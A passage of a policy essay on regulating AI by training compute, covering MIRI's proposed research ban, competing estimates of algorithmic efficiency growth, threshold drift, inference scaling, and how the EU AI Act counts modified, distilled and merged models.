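If efficiency gains depend on scale, controlling compute achieves much of what restricting papers would. A student with one graphics card can read about a method whose gains appear at 10^24 FLOP but can't benefit much from it. A cap on compute also makes such methods harder to discover, because researchers often can't tell which ideas will scale until they try them in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, even without restrictions on papers.

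Their argument also changes how to interpret the past rate of progress. If most of the measured gain came from training transformers with more and more compute, a compute cap would have prevented it, but a ban on new papers would not have, since the crucial paper was already public. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year as compute budgets rise, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. The threefold annual rate in the MIRI draft may therefore be a poor forecast of progress under a fixed compute cap.

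However, Gundlach and colleagues find these large gains at a scale that is small by current standards. By the MIRI team's arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under ten days. That is about one-eightieth of the draft's cap and less than one-seven-hundredth of the EU's threshold, so an invention as important as the transformer could help a developer well below both. The fact that the gains depend on scale is some reassurance about hobbyists, but much less about a company with a few million dollars to spend.

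A ban on papers about new architectures would also leave out work on data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Small developers can make similar reductions in compute. A research rule would have to cover datasets and methods of choosing data too.

### Whether ordinary research would fall under the ban

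The MIRI draft defines the scope of its ban in two ways. Article VIII covers improvements that are "significant" or "dramatic", but the explanatory notes would extend the ban to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable. The table applies both definitions to some hypothetical projects.

| Project | Wording of Article VIII | Wording of the notes |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture that cuts training compute sevenfold | Covered | Covered |
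| A change to the training procedure that saves 20 percent | Probably free | Covered |
| A better filter for choosing which web pages to train on | Depends on the size of the gain | Covered |
| A way to train one large model across many small, unmonitored sites | Covered | Covered |
| A program that finds tumours in medical scans | Free | Free, unless its methods also improve general-purpose models |

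Neither version solves the scoping problem. The narrower wording could permit four separate improvements that each save 20 percent of compute, which together would cut compute by about 59 percent if they didn't overlap. The wider wording would cover a large part of everyday machine learning research. Scher and colleagues accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI" because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their case for the ban therefore depends heavily on how large one thinks that risk is.

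The division would also have to judge methods early, when that is hardest to do. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in small experiments, and some such ideas might even make small models worse. An official reading the first paper on such a method would have little reason to restrict it.

One part of the draft treaty works better because officials would not have to predict which new methods are dangerous. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before each run. This would delay many harmless methods, but it would regulate training rather than publication. A government could adopt the approved list without the ban on papers, although foreign developers outside the treaty could then read about the new methods and use them.

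Another difficulty is that some safety research also makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers the raters prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, which also made chatbots much more useful. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so the division would have to decide whether a similar discovery was mainly a safety measure or an advance in capability.

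The draft's precedents come mostly from fields with clearer boundaries than AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration decide what information about nuclear weapons is secret, so they are looking for only one subject. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications, but there officials are reviewing a finished invention. The *Progressive* case left the constitutionality of the nuclear rule unresolved, as Scher and colleagues concede.

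### Methods that companies already keep secret

Leading companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training compute and data, citing competition as well as safety. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and concludes that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary. At that extreme, a capability that takes one developer 10^26 FLOP would take another about 1.6 × 10^24, well under the EU's threshold. Efficiency also varies a lot among models from the same company, so secret methods can't explain all of the difference.

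Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories should guard their algorithms much more closely so that China couldn't steal them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also require large developers to secure their important methods. Both proposals would let developers use what they discover and help them keep their lead, whereas the MIRI draft would stop them from doing the research.

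Commercial secrecy seems to delay competitors for only a limited time. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek appeared to catch up within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to fast progress in efficiency and possibly to distillation. DeepSeek then published its method and released its model's weights. However, the findings on proprietary methods suggest that knowledge often spreads more slowly.

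### The reply from supporters of open research

People who want research to stay open can point to the benefits a ban would take away. Cheaper training helps universities study models they otherwise couldn't afford to build, and helps small security firms train models to find flaws in their customers' software. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims about its methods. If governments restricted only publication, companies would keep improving their models while independent safety researchers knew less and less about how those models worked.

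Scher and colleagues avoid this last objection, since their treaty would stop the companies' research too. On defence, they reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually win, as perhaps in cybersecurity, attackers may get capable models before the systems they target are secure. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but it applies more strongly to research that makes models more dangerous than to a method that cuts electricity use by 20 percent.

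They also expect "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" because research on applications would remain legal. That seems optimistic. Biologists can now model proteins with transformers because researchers working on translation were free to publish a general method. Under the treaty, biologists could keep applying old methods to new problems but would get few new methods.

Withholding a paper achieves little if somebody else will soon make the same discovery independently. Two master's students reproduced GPT-2 within months, and an amateur's letter about the hydrogen bomb ended the government's case against *The Progressive*. The MIRI team answers that the treaty would forbid the second discovery as well as the first. Most researchers obey the law, and relatively few could advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff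 and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse surveillance on this scale, but argue that a private company with an aligned superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. The surveillance would also work best against large projects, which need so many chips that inspectors could probably find them anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. A compute cap would miss them too, and they are one of the main reasons for a research ban.

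## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

People who support compute thresholds, people who would regulate something else, and people who would also restrict research disagree partly about how closely a model's capability still follows the compute used to train it. If the link is close, a regulator can find the models worth testing by measuring training compute. If better methods have weakened the link, a threshold will miss some of those models and cover many that are no longer worth testing.

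### Three estimates of rising efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Researchers agree that it rises fast, but their estimates of the yearly increase range from about threefold to about sixtyfold.

The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023. It uses about 231 language models and measures how well each one predicts the next word in standard collections of text. The starting point is a scaling law that relates a model's error to its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D. The paper then replaces both with "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

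N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

A model from 2023 therefore counts as larger than an identical one from 2018, by an amount that depends on the fitted values of g and h. These values imply that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months, which is a fall of slightly less than threefold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The estimate excludes everything developers do after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason.

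Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with tests of what models can do. (Anson Ho also led the 2024 paper.) A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. So they combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave every model and every benchmark a place on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. They then related capability S to training compute C:

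S = k × ln C + q

k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and q measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes built with the same methods and data. Only three groups were suitable, all of them Meta's Llama models, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. After one year of that improvement, a developer can reach the same S with about one-sixth of the compute (a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168)).

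The estimate of yearly efficiency growth depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability increases with compute. If k is small, the method attributes more of past progress to better algorithms and data. With the value of k from Llama 2 alone, the estimate is about fourfold a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1 it is about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50 times a year, and they don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the older models.

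The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines how quickly the training compute needed to reach a known capability falls. It combines estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), it fits a line through the successive models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

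The separate lines vary widely. The compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year at 45 points but only twofold at 50 points, where the estimate is based on two models released five weeks apart. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which would make later models look too efficient. The author removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold, so the objection mostly failed. The reader's other complaints are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models are more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the reader agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. The author forecast twentyfold progress for the following year,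 with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | Predicting text; pre-training only; 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Benchmark scores of leading models, without distilled ones |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (author's forecast for the next year) | Cheapest model to reach a given score, including distilled ones; 2023 to 2025 |

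Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure how fast companies catch up to existing capabilities, while others measure how fast they reach new ones. Catching up should be faster, because a company copying an existing capability knows that it is possible, can read how others achieved it, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. A regulator who wants to know how soon many more people could build a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate, but the data for that rate are the weakest.

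Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's review of estimates of this effect gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Such estimates often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill calculated that dropping this assumption could make one paper's estimated rate as much as nine times slower. A simpler comparison between two models implies a rate of about two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

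### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose that some dangerous ability took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at that figure. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = 10^26 / r^t

The table gives the result three years later, in October 2026, and the time until the ability slips below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

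| Yearly fall | Compute needed after three years | Time to fall below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

Even at the lowest rate, a developer could now train such a model without reaching either the American or the European figure. With a tenfold decline each year, the model would only just reach the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The last row is probably too extreme, because it extrapolates two years of noisy data to three years. The decline may also slow as the amount of compute gets smaller, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest efficiency gains appear only in big training runs.

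If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) in October 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Models just above and just below the threshold therefore become more capable every year.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Training compute can differ more than tenfold between large models released five months apart. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

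In DeepSeek's technical report, V3 and Llama score almost the same on MMLU (88.5 and 88.6 percent). V3 did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (59.1 against 51.1), and on 500 competition mathematics problems (90.2 against 73.8). DeepSeek ran this comparison itself, and it had trained V3 partly on the outputs of another of its models. Still, Llama, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, did no better overall on these tests than V3, which was trained with a third of the compute needed for that presumption.

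Time alone can't explain the gap. An elevenfold reduction in compute over five months would amount to roughly 350-fold in a year, far above even MIRI's estimate, so much of the gap must come from differences between the two developers. This problem for thresholds is separate from drift, because two models trained in the same year with the same compute can differ a good deal in ability.

DeepSeek has since improved its models without using much more compute. In September 2025 it released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which by Epoch AI's estimate took a total of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index as it then stood. Llama 3.1 405B, with ten times the training compute, had scored below 30. Part of that improvement came from letting the newer model work through a problem before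 answering, which uses compute that no threshold counts.

### Capability added after pre-training

A developer can also improve a trained model's performance by using more inference compute, as OpenAI did with o1. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a person or program picks the best or most common answer.

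Game-playing programs got stronger by using more computation to choose each move long before language models benefited from extra computation at run time. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017, was far stronger when it searched through possible moves than when the same trained network chose a move without searching.

Parallel attempts are easy to put into numbers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

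1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and somebody has to recognise which one worked. This is often hard with an essay but easy with a cyberattack, because the attacker can see whether they got in.

Fifty attempts at a task take very little compute compared with a training run. Using a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Fifty attempts of 100,000 tokens each take about 3.7 × 10^17 operations, ignoring the extra compute for attention over long texts. That is about one nine-millionth of the compute used to train V3. Compute use becomes large when millions of people use a model, or when one user wants a large gain on a hard task. Ellis-Mohr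 and colleagues note that accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

Models make good use of this extra computation only if they have learned to reason, which many developers now teach them through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training adjusts its weights to make successful lines of reasoning more likely. A developer can do this with a model it already has, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training used about 20 percent of R1's compute, which would bring the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reports that V3 scored 39 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and R1 scored 80 percent.

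A threshold on total training compute includes reinforcement learning, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more mathematical ability than one used for pre-training, so the total is a weaker guide to what the model can do. Erben and colleagues accept that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any particular task. This makes compute less useful to a regulator worried about a particular task, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

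OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model released in April 2025, ranks near the top in capability, although Epoch AI considers it likely to have used less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, o4-mini scored 2.47. That put it just behind OpenAI's larger o3 (2.51) and above GPT-4.5 (2.09) and Claude Opus 4 (2.26), both of which Epoch AI places well over the threshold. The scale probably favours reasoning models, because many of its benchmarks test mathematics and reasoning. A regulator would have been in contact with OpenAI anyway because of its larger models, but not with a smaller company that had only a model like o4-mini.

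Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the consequences depend on where developers use the extra inference compute. If they use it mostly when customers run a model, he expects it to "derail the current paradigm" of training compute thresholds. He also expects it to make open weights less important, since anyone who downloads a model would have to pay for a lot of computation to get the best from it. That expense would hinder an attacker who needs a model to do a great deal of work much more than one who needs only fifty attempts.

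Developers can also spend inference compute during training. One method is to let a model think at length about hard questions, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. Ord considers the effects of this more ambiguous. It might revive the growth of pre-training or lead to models that improve themselves. A regulator could at least count this compute, because the developer uses it before release.

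Ansari points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the 2023 US reporting rule accounted for inference. In one of Ansari's examples, a model that answers at once needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach an ability that a model making many attempts reaches with only 10^24. These figures are illustrative, not measured, so they shouldn't count as evidence of a hundredfold saving in training compute.

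Regulating inference directly would be difficult. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people run models, and found that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But none was adequate against a capable state running a model on its own computers, and those that depend on large cloud companies are much less effective when people run open weights themselves. A cloud company can easily notice a huge training run, but finding dangerous use would require sorting through vast numbers of small requests, which would also intrude much more on customers' privacy.

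### How many models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI's public list has 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate is much less certain. The newest models on the list are from around mid-2025, so today's totals must be higher.

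These counts involve a good deal of guesswork, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. Because the method assumes that capability follows compute, its estimates can't be used as evidence that it does.

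The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow quickly. In the main projection of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold about every eighteen months. That projection gives around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in the slower scenario and 80 in the faster one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 90 percent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

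A threshold that moves with the largest training run would avoid this growth. In the same forecast, about 15 models a year have training compute within a factor of ten of the largest model at the time of their release, and this number stays roughly stable. About 7 a year are within a factor of three. An agency could plan its staffing around a stable number of models, whereas a fixed threshold would give it more work every year.

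### The advice to raise the EU's threshold

In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Erben and colleagues found conflicting reasons for changing the threshold. As methods improve, the EU would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities. But a lower threshold would cover many more models, and the regulator can properly examine only a limited number. Society's adaptation is a reason to raise the threshold. For example, a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw is less dangerous once companies have used similar models to find and fix those flaws. The study's advice doesn't bind the Commission or represent its view.

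They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. In their view, compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and 10^25 already covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. If a dangerous ability spreads to smaller models, they would want the EU to respond mainly in other ways, such as by using the Commission's power to designate individual models. Lowering the threshold would be a last resort, partly because it could bring in many old models unless the law also set a cut-off date.

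Erben and colleagues preferred continuous assessment by a permanent body of experts to an automatic rule, such as a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. An automatic rule would make it harder for companies to plan, and a leading laboratory could influence its competitors' duties by choosing what to disclose about its own training runs. They also suggested that regulators publish the likely range of future thresholds, so that a company starting a six-month training run knows roughly what to expect.

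The proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP was meant to cover 10 to 20 models, but it would do so only briefly. By Epoch AI's numbers, it would have covered about two models in mid-2025 and around 10 at the start of 2026, and would cover about 30 by the start of 2027. The proposal to review the threshold frequently therefore matters more than the proposed number.

The Commission has not raised the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. Keeping the threshold fixed helps companies plan, but it means that the AI Office started enforcing the rules in August 2026 with a threshold designed for the models of 2023.

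### Why one number cannot serve both goals

Erben and colleagues ask whether the EU wants to learn about the newest models or to cover every model above some level of capability. The thresholds these goals require grow further apart every year. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP and a certain dangerous ability takes a tenth of that, so that both goals call for a threshold of 10^25. The threshold for the newest models should rise with the largest run, by 4.6-fold a year on Epoch AI's main projection, while the threshold for the dangerous ability should fall, by threefold a year on the lowest of the three estimates.

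| Years from now | Threshold for finding the frontier | Threshold for covering the ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 190 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2,600 |

If a legislator keeps the threshold at 10^25 as a compromise, after two years it will cover many ordinary models and miss anyone who builds the dangerous ability with a ninth of that compute. The ratio would grow more slowly if the largest training runs grew less quickly. That may be happening, since Epoch AI notes in its review that capabilities improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth". But if capabilities improve while compute stays flat, compute also becomes less useful for identifying the most capable models.

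A rising threshold still seems useful for identifying the frontier. Most of the best-known models of mid-2025 were on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, but the company's other models were on it. DeepSeek is a more worrying exception, because V3 and R1 were influential and the company had no models above 10^25 on the list.

A compute threshold seems much less suited to covering a fixed danger. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would burden a great many developers that such a rule is supposed to spare, and it would need lowering again within a year. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models likely to exceed 10^23, fewer than half of which met its criteria for a notable model. A government with this goal would need another trigger, such as a test for the dangerous ability itself.

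### Evidence that would settle the question

To test this at the frontier, someone could list the twenty most capable models released in a year and count how many used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A moving threshold would still work as a first filter if 18 or 19 did, but it would miss too many capable models if only 12 did. Outsiders can't run this test reliably because they don't know the training compute of many leading models. The AI Office knows more, but companies have to notify it only about models above the threshold, and the test also requires figures for capable models below it. The office could use its new power to request information from the developers of those models.

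The rate of drift is harder to measure. Erben and colleagues suggest that enforcement authorities should fund experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, who removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Running such experiments on the largest models would be prohibitively expensive, and results from small models may not apply to larger ones.

A forecast in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* offers an easier check. The reader who had criticised the method predicted that, by 29 September 2026, the model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level on the index with the least training compute would have used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The post's author thought a fall of that size quite likely. That date has passed, so researchers with good compute estimates could now check the forecast, provided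 they score the old and new models on the same version of the index. A figure near 3 × 10^23 would mean a thirteenfold fall in one year, and no fixed threshold could keep up with that. If the lowest figure were still above 10^24, the fall would be less than fourfold, and a regulator who revised the threshold every year might just keep up.

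## What counts as one model, and which models fall outside

Even a well-chosen threshold requires a definition of "a model", just as a rule about papers would have required a definition of dangerous research. The EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). This hardly matters if one company trains a network once and then sells it. But developers also retrain each other's models, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and combine several models in one product.

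The European Commission admits that such techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. By convention, it counts the large pre-training run and everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. A company that keeps improving a model for two years therefore still has one model, with one running total of compute.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

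When another company modifies a model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning of the model, in which it learned from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Another company would have to use about 36 times as much compute to cross the one-third threshold.

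The rule is easier to picture in terms of data. If the modifier retrains all N parameters on D_new tokens, and the original developer used D_old, the condition is

6 × N × D_new > ⅓ × 6 × N × D_old

The parameter count N cancels out, so the new training data must exceed a third of the original (D_new > D_old / 3). Someone modifying Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would need more than 5.2 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number would treat identical modifications differently.

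When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this fallback would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the usual threshold. Whether a modifier becomes a provider can therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed.

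A new provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, which is what the Commission intended.

The threshold may be too high to catch some important changes. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about a quarter as much compute as training V3. Another company doing the same work would have stayed below the one-third threshold, even though the model's score on a hard mathematics competition doubled. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the threshold is only an indicator, but the company would have had no warning from its own compute count.

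The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Commission has also not specified whether a company must add up the modifications it makes to a model over time. Three updates that each use 15 percent of the original compute would together pass the one-third threshold, though none would alone.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explore a different test in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre. They see no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, and suggest measuring how much its behaviour has changed, either directly or through proxies such as compute.

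Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A tester scores both versions in four broad areas, which *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists as attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the versions is the sum of the differences:

d = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + |A₃ − B₃| + |A₄ − B₄|

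If the original scores 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the modified version scores 3, 3, 5 and 4, the distance between them is 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If a second modification moves the scores by another 2 in the same direction, the distance from the original becomes 5. Small changes therefore add up, which would fill the gap that Orrick identified.

A broad profile can miss a narrow change. A model that became much better at cyberattacks and at nothing else might have almost the same profile as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a second method that is more sensitive to such changes, in which the tester gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and compares their answers one by one. The measure of similarity is

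κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how far the two versions actually agree and c_exp is how far two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. If c_obs is 0.8 and c_exp is 0.5, κ is 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The result depends heavily on the questions, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks would have to ask about cyberattacks.

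Neither method covers a model that keeps its abilities but becomes more likely to use them harmfully. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of a model's tendencies, but they leave that to later work and the choice of threshold to policymakers. Judging by behaviour is closer to the law's purpose than counting compute, but no one can know whether the duties apply until the modified model is finished and tested.

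### Distilled and merged models

A distilled model (the student) learns from the outputs of another model (the teacher) and can acquire much of the teacher's ability, but the European Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. They do require the student's developer to count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded outputs, because choosing the best 10 answers out of 100 requires generating all 100. Compute used to generate data that anyone can download is exempt, since that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

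Suppose a company trains a 200-billion-parameter teacher model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens of private data, using about 2 operations per parameter for each token. The company keeps half of those tokens and trains a 20-billion-parameter student model on them.

| What the company counts | Student's total | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.0 × 10^23 | No |
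| Also generating the data it kept | 2.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Also generating the data it discarded (the Commission's rule) | 4.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Also training the teacher | 5.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

There are good reasons to leave out the last row. If the teacher's training counted, every student of a large model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, even one trained only to summarise invoices. A student's developer may also not know how much compute went into another company's teacher. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a helper model's training carries over to the model it helps. But excluding the teacher's training leaves out the source of much of the student's ability, so the Commission would have to notice a dangerous student and designate it individually.

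When a company distils its own model, it is also unclear whether the student and teacher count as one model or two. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model, which might include the student. But it excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, which suggests they are separate models. Whether the student inherits the teacher's duties could depend on the answer.

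When developers build a model from the weights of several existing ones, the Commission adds the compute that went into those weights to the new model's total. For mixture-of-experts models built this way, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, because combining existing models mostly reuses abilities they already have. Five components of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each would total 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's method, which is above the EU's threshold, but 3 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' method. Some developers will have an incentive to design around whichever definition a regulator picks.

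### Products built from several models

The EU AI Act separates models from the systems that contain them. Legislators wanted the distinction to be clear "to enable legal certainty" (*Recital 97*), but it leaves out much about products that combine models and tools.

A security firm might build an agent from a web browser, a program for running code, and three language models, each trained by a different company with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the three models took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the EU applies its threshold to each model separately, so it does not presume that any of them poses systemic risk. The firm is the provider of the AI system, and the companies remain responsible for their models. If a company has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, the European Commission treats the firm as that model's provider instead.

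Erben and colleagues think it is right not to add the models' compute together. In their view, a group of models usually has no abilities beyond those of its members, so if no member is dangerous, the group is unlikely to be. This is persuasive for a program that just sends each question to whichever model answers it best, but less so for an agent with tools. A model that can suggest where to look for a software flaw becomes more useful to an attacker once it can run code to check. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that tools change what a model can do, but they count this as a change to the system rather than to the model, because the weights stay the same.

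The EU's rules for systems may not cover what its rules for models miss. They depend mainly on what a system is for, and the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the purpose and risk category of agentic systems can be hard to discern. The Commission can consider a model's use of tools when designating it, but would still have to decide which of the agent's three models to designate.

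### Specialised models and the case of Evo 2

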